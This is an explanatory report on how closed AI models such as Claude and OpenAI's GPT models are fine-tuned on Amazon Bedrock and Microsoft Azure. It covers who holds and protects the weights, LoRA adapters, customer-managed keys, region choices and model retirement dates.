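# Fine-tuning closed AI models on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds: who holds the weights and who must protect them

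## Who is involved when a closed model is tuned in a cloud

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights secret and lets outsiders use it only through a service. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model computes with. Developers set them by training, and anyone with a copy essentially has the model. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Google's Gemini are all closed models.

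Many organisations want a closed model to behave in a particular way, such as writing in a house style or sorting insurance claims into the firm's own categories. One way to achieve this is fine-tuning, or tuning for short, which means training an existing model further on the customer's examples. Customers cannot download a closed model, so the training has to happen where the weights are. For the models discussed here, that is in the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

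Three parties are involved. The developer is the company that trained the original model. The base weights are that model's numbers before any customer's training. The cloud operator, which is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, runs the machines and the tuning service. The customer supplies the training data and uses the tuned model, changing how the model behaves without holding its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the ways of sharing a model, from fully private to fully open. A model that outsiders can tune through an interface still falls on the closed side of that range.

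The developer stands to lose its base weights, and the customer its training data and the tuned model, which contains some of the customer's knowledge. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) advertises tuning as a way of "encoding company and domain knowledge". The cloud operator has all three on its machines at once.

### Why stolen weights matter

While a model is available only through a service, the companies in charge can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults for all users at once. If the weights are stolen, the companies can do none of this for the stolen copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers models whose developers deliberately publish the weights. Users of these models can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model. They can also train the model to stop refusing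 harmful requests, as people have already done with thousands of text models. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use the same methods.

A thief who had the weights would need little else. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists two further requirements. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which a thief might work out from the weights. RAND compared the running cost with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These prices are old, but running a stolen model still costs far less than developing one, because the thief does not pay for the data, research or training.

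No one can undo the theft either, because a copied weight file keeps working and can't be cancelled like a stolen password. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a file is public, hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those that people have saved or posted elsewhere.

It is hard to know how often model weights are stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both findings can be true if leaks are not counted as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is also limited reassurance, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to hide it, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

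### Why the training machines must read the weights

A tuning job starts with a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the customer would like. The training machine runs a prompt through the model's layers, which consist mostly of large matrices that it multiplies the incoming numbers by in turn. It compares the model's prediction with the desired answer to measure the error, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each trainable number would affect that error. It adjusts those numbers slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next examples.

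Both the forward and backward passes use the base weights as ordinary numbers, even when the job leaves those weights unchanged. The most common method of this kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, "freezes" the original matrices so that training does not change them, but it still multiplies every input by them (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). The paper reports that tuning all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of memory on the graphics chips, and that LoRA cut this to 350 GB. The base weights alone occupy 350 GB at 2 bytes each, so nearly all the memory LoRA still needs is for the base model.

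Encryption does not remove this exposure. It protects files on a disk (encryption at rest) and on a network (encryption in transit), but software has to decrypt them and load them into memory before the chips can compute with them. Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) promises both kinds of encryption, and in its design the training machines load the frozen weights together with the customer's dataset. The developer's secret weights and the customer's secret data are therefore both in the memory of the cloud operator's machines during the job.

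Holding the encryption key gives a customer only limited control over a tuned model. A customer-managed key is kept in the cloud operator's key service, but the customer controls it and can withdraw it. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes how such keys work on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers. Bedrock obtains a grant to use the key, then sends decryption requests to the key service. By withdrawing the key, the customer can stop the model file from being opened later, but this gives them no control over weights already in memory.

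A machine can read the weights without any person being able to copy them. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full file, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. Operator access does need examining. This is the ability of the cloud operator's staff or systems to read data or weights on its machines. Confidential computing aims to address this weakness with hardware that protects data and programs from the machine's operator while they are in use.

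### A full copy or an adapter

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model and produces a second model as large as the first. The alternative is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed.

LoRA builds an adapter as follows. Take one matrix of base weights, W, with d rows and k columns. Full tuning would replace it with W plus a correction of the same size. LoRA requires the correction to be the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The layer then computes with

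W + BA

and training changes only B and A. (In practice a fixed scaling factor multiplies BA.) B starts out as all zeros, so on the first step the tuned model behaves exactly like the original. The number r is the rank, and it sets how rich a correction the adapter can express. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. Customers give up little in quality, at least on the older models of that study: on a standard set of language tests, the model RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 after full tuning of 355 million weights and 89.0 with a LoRA adapter of 0.8 million.

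According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), full tuning of a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows trains d_in × d_out weights, while LoRA trains r × (d_in + d_out), where r is the adapter's rank. Developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a model has 80 layers and 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each (140 GB). The attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, has four matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, and adapters are usually applied to these. A rank-16 adapter for one matrix has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights, compared with 67.1 million in the matrix itself. The adapters for all 320 matrices have about 84 million weights in total.

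| Illustrative model | Full changed copy | Rank-16 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| One 8,192 × 8,192 matrix | 67.1 million weights | 262,144 weights |
| Whole model | 70 billion weights, 140 GB | about 84 million weights, 168 MB |
| 100 customers | 14 TB | 140 GB shared base, plus about 17 GB of adapters |

Adapters are commercially attractive because, as the bottom row shows, a cloud operator can keep one base model in memory and swap adapters as requests arrive. Full copies would need a separate deployment for each customer.

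The difference is even larger for custody. A thief who takes a full changed copy has a working model and does not need the original. An adapter does not work without the base weights it was trained against, so stealing one would hurt the customer, whose data shaped it, but would not give the thief the developer's main asset. However, RAND expects the size of leading models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice, and a 168 MB adapter lacks that protection.

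An operator can add the adapter product BA to the base weights W once and store the sum, which saves time when answering requests. The merged file is as large as the base model and runs without a separate adapter. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers the original W, so a merged copy needs the same protection as the base weights. Product descriptions do not always make clear whether a customer's tuned model is stored as a full copy or an adapter. In 2024, AWS described making "a separate copy of the base foundation model" and training that copy, while Google described storing only adapter weights.

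An adapter also ties the customer to the operator, because it works only while somebody serves the exact model it was trained on. Cloud operators set an end-of-life date for each model, after which they stop serving it and, usually, the versions tuned from it. After that date, a customer that has kept its adapter file may have no model to run it on.

### Two custody patterns

Some developers place their weights with a separate company, an arrangement that can be called outside custody. Anthropic does this with AWS, and OpenAI with Microsoft. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that AWS keeps a dedicated account for each developer's models, deploys the models inside its own network, and gives the developers no access to those accounts. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because developers cannot see their prompts. It also means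 that Anthropic cannot inspect the place where its own weights are running, so it must rely on AWS's promises and whatever AWS agrees to show it.

The custodian may also be a competitor, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all build their own AI models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. It reports that the deals give the cloud companies varying degrees of access to intellectual property related to the developers' models, and warns that the companies might use what they learn in rival products. Weights are part of this concern, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that access to them can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. The FTC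 staff had the companies' confidential documents up to September 2024, but aggregated or anonymised details where confidentiality required it. Their study is good evidence that cloud companies have some form of access to developers' intellectual property, but it does little to show whether any particular operator's engineers can open a weight file.

Outside custody also differs from deal to deal. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and also has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. The same agreement made that licence non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to serve its products on any cloud. By late 2026, AWS listed an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in its Bedrock documentation. A developer that puts its weights on several clouds has to check every custodian, because a thief could steal the weights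 by getting past any one of them.

Google's Gemini is the main case of in-house custody, where the developer owns the cloud. The base weights never pass to another company, and no contract is needed to divide the duty of guarding them. Dishonest employees and skilled intruders remain as much of a danger as anywhere else. Anthropic has its own strong reasons to press AWS about security, and a customer of both can hope to benefit from that pressure. Gemini customers lack this possible benefit because Google is both the developer and the cloud operator.

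Anyone who has to judge one of these arrangements, from either side, needs answers to four questions:

1. Where is each copy? The list should cover the stored base weights, the copies in the memory of training and serving machines, any checkpoints saved during the job, and the tuned model, with a note of whether it is an adapter, a merged file or a full copy.
2. Who can read it? Encryption answers this for disks and networks. For a running job the answer turns on operator access.
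3. Who must protect it? The duty may come from a contract, from a law, or from a developer's published security policy, and a duty to guard the customer's data need not extend to the developer's weights.
4. What evidence is there? A sentence in a cloud operator's documentation is a promise. An outside auditor's report is better, if it covers the right machines. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware showing which software it is running, is evidence that a developer or customer can check for itself.

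## Following a Claude tuning job on Amazon Bedrock

Claude on Amazon Bedrock is the clearest example of outside custody. AWS opened only one Claude model to general tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in its Oregon Region (a group of data centres that AWS runs as a separate unit). AWS stopped accepting new tuning jobs on 10 March 2026 and stopped serving the model in Oregon on 10 September. The route a job took still matters because Bedrock has tuned other companies' models in the same way, and a newer Claude would probably follow the same route.

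### The account that holds Claude's weights

Claude's weights are in AWS's data centres before any customer submits a job. AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated "model deployment account", an isolated set of storage and machines with its own permissions. The Bedrock service team owns and operates these accounts, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a write-up of a talk by Raj Pathak at AWS's re:Inforce conference. Poolside, another developer with models on Bedrock, uses the same term and tells its customers that its models are encrypted when stored there. So Anthropic keeps the original weights but can't open the account that holds AWS's working copy.

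AWS used a different name in 2024. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* (2024) each developer had an "escrow account" to which it uploaded its models. Escrow normally means that a neutral party holds something for two others and releases it on agreed terms. AWS is not neutral here, since it sells the service and builds rival models. What the guide described was a one-way set of permissions: Bedrock could call the models in the escrow account, but the escrow account had no permission to reach Bedrock's own accounts. A developer's software therefore had no permitted way to pass customers' prompts back to the developer. (That separation no longer covers every model, because AWS now makes access to some of them conditional on sharing prompts and answers with the developer.)

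The current wording is harder on the developer, because a company that can upload to an account might also be able to check what is in it. A developer negotiating this arrangement should ask who copies the weights and the software that runs them into the account, whether the transfer leaves copies anywhere else, and what records of later access AWS will provide.

### From the training file to the running model

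The customer first writes a file of examples, one per line, and puts it in a storage bucket in its own AWS account. It then creates a service role, a set of permissions that Bedrock uses to run the job. Every job request must name a service role, according to AWS's reference page *create_model_customization_job*. The permissions can be narrow. *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a January 2025 article by AWS employees Vishal Naik and Sumeet Tripathi that HKU SPACE reposted, includes a sample role and uses a Llama model as its example. The role can read the training data, can write only to the results bucket, and works only for tuning jobs from the customer's own account.

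The request also specifies the base model, the location of the files and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The customer can add an encryption key and a private network. AWS's *Model customization access and security* recommends using the private network, which lets Bedrock read the training file over a private connection inside the customer's own part of the cloud and lets the customer restrict who else can reach the bucket. This protects the file but does not change who can read the weights. At this point the base weights have not moved, and no tuned weights exist yet.

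Training takes place on AWS's side. Bedrock starts the job in the developer's deployment account, which neither Anthropic nor the customer can enter. It assumes the role and brings the examples from the customer's bucket to the weights, which are never sent to the customer. SageMaker, AWS's general machine-learning service, does the training and has read-only access to the customer's account, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*.

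In 2024 AWS said that a hardware module on each training machine encrypted the customer's data in memory. That helps if someone steals the hardware, but the training program still has to work with unencrypted data. Tuning for Claude 3 Haiku ran only in Oregon, so a European company had to send its examples to the United States to tune the model.

When the job finishes, Bedrock writes only the training metrics to the customer's bucket and puts the tuned model in a bucket that AWS controls. A customer might expect to receive the weights too, because the reference page for job requests mentions permission to write "model artifacts" to a bucket.

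It is not entirely clear whose account holds that second bucket. According to the article that HKU SPACE reposted, the tuned model goes into "the model provider AWS account". Read literally, this would mean Anthropic ends up with its customers' tuned models. Naik and Tripathi probably mean the deployment account that AWS runs for each developer, which is where the bucket for tuned models sits according to Pathak's talk. They also promise that developers have no access to training data. A customer with sensitive examples should still ask AWS to confirm the location in writing.

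To use the tuned model, the customer bought Provisioned Throughput, AWS's name for capacity reserved for a single customer. Bedrock loads the model onto the reserved machines, and the customer sends prompts and receives answers. Since 16 July 2025, AWS has also offered pay-per-token serving of tuned models, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. That option covers only a short list of base models, including several of Amazon's Nova models, according to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* on the personal blog Barking Iguana. For Claude 3 Haiku, AWS's launch instructions called for reserved capacity.

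| Stage | Base weights | Tuned weights | Customer's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job | Deployment account run by AWS | None yet | Customer's bucket |
| Training | Memory of AWS's training machines | Memory of the same machines | Customer's bucket and the training machines |
| Storage | Bucket for base models, run by AWS | Separate bucket, run by AWS | Customer's bucket |
| Serving | Deployment account run by AWS | Memory of the reserved machines | Customer's bucket |

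Customers can make more copies of the tuned weights. Since 1 August 2024 they have been able to share tuned models with other AWS accounts and copy them to other Regions. Since 16 October 2025 they have also been able to use one tuned model as the starting point for another. A full list of where the tuned weights are has to include the shared, copied and further-tuned models.

AWS says that Bedrock keeps none of the training file after the job. The tuned weights can still reveal some of it, because a tuned model sometimes repeats its training examples in its answers. In 2024 AWS advised customers not to train on confidential data. More recently, it has advised them to filter out such data if the application should not reveal it. A customer who has already trained on confidential data has to delete the tuned model, remove that data from the file and train again.

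### A full copy or an adapter?

In 2026, AWS was still promising customers that tuning would work on "a private copy" of the model. Taken literally, that means a second full set of weights. It could also mean only that one customer's training does not affect anyone else's model, which an adapter would achieve just as well.

AWS does not appear to have said publicly whether Bedrock uses LoRA or trains the entire model. When a customer asked on AWS's question-and-answer site, in *What kind of fine-tuning does Bedrock do?*, the reply pointed to the general documentation on custom models.

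The indirect evidence on whether a tuned Claude model is a full copy or an adapter is mixed. Reserved capacity suits full copies, but AWS may have sold access that way for commercial reasons. Pay-per-token serving makes more sense with adapters, but that is a clue about Nova and only weak evidence about Claude. In the 2024 design, the reserved machines could read from both the base-model and tuned-model buckets, so they might have loaded an adapter on top of a base model, or a complete model from either bucket.

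A developer in Anthropic's position should assume that each tuned model is a full copy of the weights until AWS confirms otherwise. Each one would then be another file worth stealing, and the developer would need to know how many there were. Whether it is a full copy matters less to the customer, who can't download the tuned model either way and can't use it after AWS retires the base model.

### What the customer's key controls

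By default, Bedrock encrypts tuned models with keys that AWS owns. Customers can't see these keys, manage them or audit their use, so they must trust AWS with this part of the protection. A customer-managed key gives the customer some control and a record of requests to use it.

Bedrock encrypts the model file with a data key that it gets from AWS's key service. The customer's key encrypts that data key. To open the model later, Bedrock has to send the encrypted data key back to the key service to be decrypted.

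Bedrock gets permission to make these requests through grants. When the customer names a key in the job request, Bedrock creates a primary grant, which lasts until the customer deletes the tuned model. The primary grant lets Bedrock check the key, obtain and decrypt data keys, and create secondary grants with fewer permissions. Secondary grants cover background tasks, such as training, copying the model or setting up reserved capacity, and each ends when its task does.

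The key also limits who inside the customer's organisation can use the model. A role needs permission to decrypt with the key before it can query the tuned model, so a company can let one team train models and another only use them. AWS also recommends adding a condition that restricts the key to requests made through Bedrock. The customer can see Bedrock's requests to the key service in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log.

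The customer can withdraw the key by revoking the grant or changing the key's policy. Either may take a short while to take effect. Bedrock should then be unable to copy the model or load it onto new machines. A customer might do this when leaving AWS or after an intruder has got into its account.

Withdrawing the key doesn't affect tuned weights already in memory. It also doesn't affect the base weights, because customers' keys apply only to tuned models. A copy in another Region can have its own key, so a customer who withdraws only the first key may leave the second copy readable. The encrypted file also stays in AWS's bucket until somebody deletes it. The log can't rule out an earlier leak, because it records only requests to the key service, not what a machine did with the model after decrypting it.

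With customer-managed keys, the customer controls the key to the tuned model's file, which contains most of Claude if tuned models are full copies. The customer can't open the file alone because it never leaves AWS's bucket, so a leak would also require a failure on AWS's side.

### The short life of Claude 3 Haiku tuning

AWS first offered Claude tuning in early 2024, through a programme led by experts. A public preview followed in July 2024 and general availability on 1 November 2024, both only for Claude 3 Haiku in Oregon. By November, that model had been on Bedrock for more than seven months. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was released three days after tuning became generally available, but AWS's mid-2026 table of tunable models does not list it.

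Anthropic promoted the service with a test on moderating comments from internet forums. Tuning raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% and cut the tokens used per query by 85%. The reduction in tokens is plausible because a tuned model has already learned rules that would otherwise have to be in the prompt. But this was the developer's own test of one narrow task, and it started from a small model from early 2024. It doesn't show how tuning compares with giving good instructions to a far stronger model, which is the comparison a customer would have to make today.

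AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes how models leave Bedrock. Claude 3 Haiku entered the "Legacy" state in Oregon on 10 March 2026. From that day customers could not start tuning jobs or buy new reserved capacity, but existing reservations kept running. On 10 June the model entered a last phase in which the developer may raise the price. On 10 September it reached end of life, after which requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer.

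A customer that finished training on 1 March 2026 had nine days to reserve capacity. If it did, it could use the tuned model for 193 days, though Anthropic could charge more for the last 92. It could not buy a second reservation if traffic grew in May. If it missed the March deadline, it had probably paid to train a model it could never run. The Legacy rules do allow new pay-per-token deployments, but those help only if the base model is on the short list.

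The customer might have had no advance warning, because tuning closes when a model enters the Legacy state, which is also when AWS promises to notify customers. Pausing a project was risky because AWS may cut off existing customers after 15 days without activity.

The untuned Claude 3 Haiku lasted longer in some other Regions, until 27 November 2026 in Canada, but the notice was even shorter in some of them. AWS says a model spends at least six months in the Legacy state, yet its table lists only 34 days for Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore, from 10 October to 13 November. Customers should plan for less time than AWS promises, and keep the training file and a set of test questions, because those are the parts of a tuned model they can take elsewhere.

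### Whether customers can tune a newer Claude

As of December 2026, customers apparently can't start new Claude tuning jobs on Bedrock. The best evidence is the table of tunable models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. On 30 July 2026, the only Claude model it listed was Claude 3 Haiku, in Oregon, even though new Haiku tuning jobs had ended more than four months earlier. AWS is slow to remove models from the table, but it does add newer ones, such as its own Nova 2 Lite.

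Anthropic's cookbook, a public collection of example code, names Claude Haiku 4.5 in its code for tuning on Bedrock. That model has been available on Bedrock since 15 October 2025, but it isn't in the tuning table. Perhaps someone updated the model names in the cookbook without checking whether AWS had opened the new model to tuning. A customer can test whether Haiku 4.5 is supported by submitting a tuning request. According to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, a request for an unsupported model or Region can fail with a message that the model identifier is invalid.

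AWS's change log for its Bedrock guide adds little evidence for this. Up to 24 August 2026 it had no entry for tuning a newer Claude, but it has none for the launch of Claude 3 Haiku tuning either. A private deal is also possible and wouldn't appear in public documents.

Based on their end-of-life dates, nine of the 15 models in the July table had closed to new tuning jobs by 30 September 2026: Claude 3 Haiku, all seven of Meta's Llama models and Amazon's image generator Nova Canvas. The other six are Amazon's own. AWS may have added more models since July, and in February 2026 it opened a separate tuning route for open-weight models. But Claude 3 Haiku was the only closed model in the table from a developer other than Amazon (OpenAI's closed models are on Bedrock but not in the table). Another developer that wants to let AWS customers tune a model while keeping its weights secret would have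 no current public example to copy, and would have to agree custody terms with AWS.

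## Following an OpenAI tuning job in Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft Foundry, the part of its Azure cloud where customers choose, tune and run AI models. OpenAI sells the same models through its own service, and since mid-2026 AWS has sold them on Bedrock. But customers who want to tune these models will soon have little choice but to use Microsoft, because OpenAI's self-serve platform will stop accepting tuning jobs on 6 January 2027 and AWS apparently doesn't offer tuning for OpenAI's closed models.

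### The licence behind Microsoft's copy of the weights

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which lets it run the models and sell them as part of its own products. AWS, which hosts Anthropic's Claude, appears to be in a weaker position.

Microsoft and OpenAI have published only summaries of the terms. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's "model and infrastructure" in products such as its Copilot assistant, under a contract that ran through 2030. The most detailed public account is the joint statement that OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October 2025, when the two companies signed a new agreement. The agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. Those rights would stay exclusive until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

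Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential development methods, would end in 2030, or sooner if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Model weights and "finetuning code" don't count as research, so this earlier end date doesn't apply to them. Microsoft therefore has rights to both the weights and the software that trains them further, which are what a tuning service needs.

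Models that OpenAI intends only for internal use count as research. Microsoft therefore had some rights even to models that OpenAI doesn't sell, but that doesn't mean it had copies of them.

The amendment of 27 April 2026 ended the exclusivity and kept the 2032 date. OpenAI's products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft's announcement doesn't list weights or tuning code again, but it describes the licence as continuing. This suggests the scope stayed the same, though only the contract could confirm that.

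The licence's long term affects OpenAI's security as well as its business. If OpenAI lost confidence in how Microsoft guards the weights, it might not be able to withdraw them before the end of 2032. Neither the October nor the April statement mentions a right to withdraw them early.

### A service separate from OpenAI's own

Microsoft says in its data and privacy documentation that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment and that they "do NOT interact" with OpenAI's services, such as ChatGPT and the OpenAI API (which other companies' software uses to reach the models). In practice, the two companies run separate copies of the same trained model, and Microsoft's copy handles requests sent to Azure without involving OpenAI's servers.

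Microsoft also promises not to make customers' prompts, answers or training data available to OpenAI. That protects customers, but OpenAI can't see what they are training its model to do. Microsoft does the monitoring instead, and its staff can read some of the prompts that its systems flag.

The promise is about customers' data. Unlike AWS, Microsoft doesn't describe a dedicated account for each model developer's models, so its page gives little information about where the base weights are stored or which Microsoft staff can access them. As on Bedrock, the model developer would also have to ask how each new model gets into the cloud operator's environment.

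### From the training file to a deployed model

A job starts with a file of examples, as it does on Bedrock. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the file must be smaller than 512 MB and contain at least ten examples. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good ones and says hundreds or thousands work best.

On Azure, the customer uploads the training file to its Foundry resource (the customer's own instance of the service), whereas on Bedrock the file stays in the customer's storage bucket and AWS reads it from there. Microsoft encrypts the uploaded copy, and the customer can delete it at any time. The customer can also import the file from Azure's storage service, but only if the storage account allows access from public networks. Allowing this access doesn't let just anyone read the file, but some companies forbid the setting and have to upload directly.

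The customer then chooses a base model, a training method and the kind of region the job may run in. Microsoft says it uses LoRA, so training produces a small adapter. AWS has not been as clear about how Bedrock fine-tunes models.

But Microsoft's explanation refers to supervised training, so OpenAI would need to ask whether the other methods also produce adapters. It would also need to ask whether Microsoft ever stores an adapter merged with the base weights.

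One job can produce several tuned models. The service saves a checkpoint, a usable snapshot of the model, after each pass through the training data. When the job ends, the customer can deploy the final model or either of the two checkpoints before it. Pausing a job also creates a checkpoint, and any checkpoint can be the starting point for further tuning. A customer that wants to delete every model tuned on its data needs to keep track of the checkpoints as well as the final model.

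Before a customer can use a tuned model, Microsoft tests it for harmful responses. Tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes by accident, so a base model that passed its developer's safety tests may fail them after a customer trains it. The service logs only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". This limits what Microsoft keeps about the customer's model, but a customer can't learn from the log why its model failed, and an auditor can't see how close another model came to failing. An automated test can also miss bad behaviour that appears only in unusual conversations.

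Microsoft says it encrypts tuned models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", meaning when they aren't loaded to answer requests. Taken literally, this wording doesn't cover even the stored file while the model is deployed. Microsoft probably does encrypt that file, but a customer with sensitive training examples should ask whether it does and whose key protects the tuned model. Microsoft offers customer-managed keys for stored data, although some preview features may not support them.

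Someone with the Foundry User role can train a model, but only an Owner can deploy it, so a company can require a second person to approve its use. Microsoft charges by the hour for a deployed model even when nobody is using it. If the model receives no requests for 15 days, Microsoft deletes the deployment but keeps the tuned model, which the customer can deploy again.

When the job ends, the customer can download a spreadsheet of training metrics, but the tuned weights stay with Microsoft. The customer can delete the weights only after deleting any deployment that uses them.

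### How region choices move the weights

With standard training, the job runs in one region and Microsoft guarantees that the data will stay there. In May 2026, Microsoft offered standard training for OpenAI's models in only three regions, two in the United States and one in Sweden. Not every model was available in all three. A European company could keep its training inside the European Union, which customers tuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock could not do.

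Global Training is cheaper and lets customers start jobs from many more places. Microsoft launched it in May 2025 in 12 regions, including Brazil South and Japan East. *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*, a post on Microsoft's blog, warned that the training data and the resulting weights might be copied to another region (davevoutila, 2025). If a Brazilian company submits a job from Brazil, Microsoft may train the model on another continent. In April 2026, Microsoft extended Global Training to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026).

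The setting is easy to overlook. Microsoft recommends Global Training for its lower price and shorter queues, and the main code sample in its instructions uses it. A note below the sample warns that this option copies data and weights out of the region. A programmer who pastes the code without changing that line may send the company's training examples abroad.

Global Training may benefit OpenAI by reducing the number of sites that need its base weights for training. The weights must be in memory wherever training takes place, and Global Training lets Microsoft train models for customers in many countries at a few sites. The benefit is limited because Microsoft also needs the base weights in every region where it answers requests.

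A third option, the Developer tier, runs jobs on spare machines at half the Global price (AliciaFrame, 2025, *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*). Microsoft can interrupt a job when it needs the machines and resume it later. To resume without starting again, the service has to save the partly trained weights somewhere, and Microsoft doesn't guarantee where data in this tier will be.

Customers can themselves use Copy Models to copy a tuned model's checkpoint to another region or subscription (a unit Azure uses for billing and permissions). *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (NandiniMuralidharan, 2025) announced the feature in August 2025. Both subscriptions must belong to the same tenant (an organisation's overall account with Microsoft), so customers can't use it to send a model to another company. Bedrock's sharing feature is less restrictive because it can share models with other AWS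 accounts.

The customer can tune or deploy the copy separately, and deleting the original does not delete it. Copying can weaken a company's own controls, because an employee with access to two subscriptions might copy a checkpoint from a closely guarded one into one where many more people can use it.

Customers choose where the model answers requests separately from where it trains. With a Global deployment, Microsoft may process prompts in any country where it runs the model. A DataZone deployment keeps processing within a larger area, such as the European Union. Microsoft says that these options change only where processing happens, not where data is stored. But a machine in another country needs the tuned weights in memory to run the tuned model. A company that must keep its tuned model in one region therefore needs Standard training and a Standard deployment.

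### Which OpenAI models customers can tune

Microsoft's documentation of May and June 2026 listed seven closed OpenAI models:

| Model | Methods | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Supervised, preference | Existing tuning customers since April 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini | Supervised | Existing tuning customers since April 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Supervised, preference | General |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | General |
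| GPT-4.1 nano | Supervised, preference | General |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement | General |
| GPT-5 | Reinforcement | By invitation |

Supervised tuning trains the model to reproduce the customer's example answers. In preference tuning, the customer supplies better and worse answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better kind more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing a good one. It can be expensive, and Microsoft automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000.

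Microsoft's general list still had GPT-5 in private preview in May, but on 30 May Microsoft announced general availability with "gated" access. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that customers need an invitation and should contact their Microsoft account team.

The newest models on the list that a customer could tune without an invitation were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. By 17 November 2026, Microsoft was serving GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft may have added newer models to the tuning list since June. If it has not, a customer without an invitation must choose between tuning an old model and writing better instructions for a much stronger one.

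Reinforcement tuning also uses the customer's own software. A customer can write a grader in Python, which Microsoft runs with no network access, 2 GB of memory and a two-minute limit. These restrictions make it hard for the grader to send anything out. Microsoft has also been testing graders that run on an outside server, and a form of tuning in which the model uses the customer's own tools as it trains. Both send the model's outputs outside the training service during the job, but neither gives the customer the weights.

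On 24 November 2026, Microsoft went further with a public preview of Programmed Training. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, sums it up as "Write the loop and Foundry runs the GPUs." The loop is the program that feeds in examples, measures the error and updates the weights, and the GPUs are the chips that do the calculations. The summary doesn't name the models that customers can train this way. If they are all open-weight, the feature creates no new risk for OpenAI. If they include OpenAI's closed models, customers' programs would be directing work on machines that hold secret weights, and OpenAI would need to know exactly what those programs can read and send out.

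### OpenAI closes its own tuning service

OpenAI is shutting its self-serve tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never tuned a model there. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes an email in which the company says it is "winding down" the service. The quoted passages give no reason, but the customer guessed that OpenAI wants to save money.

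OpenAI will keep serving existing tuned models until it shuts down their base models. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, together with every model tuned from them. A customer that tunes GPT-4.1 just before the January deadline will be able to use the tuned model for about eight days. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it gave only three months for these. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

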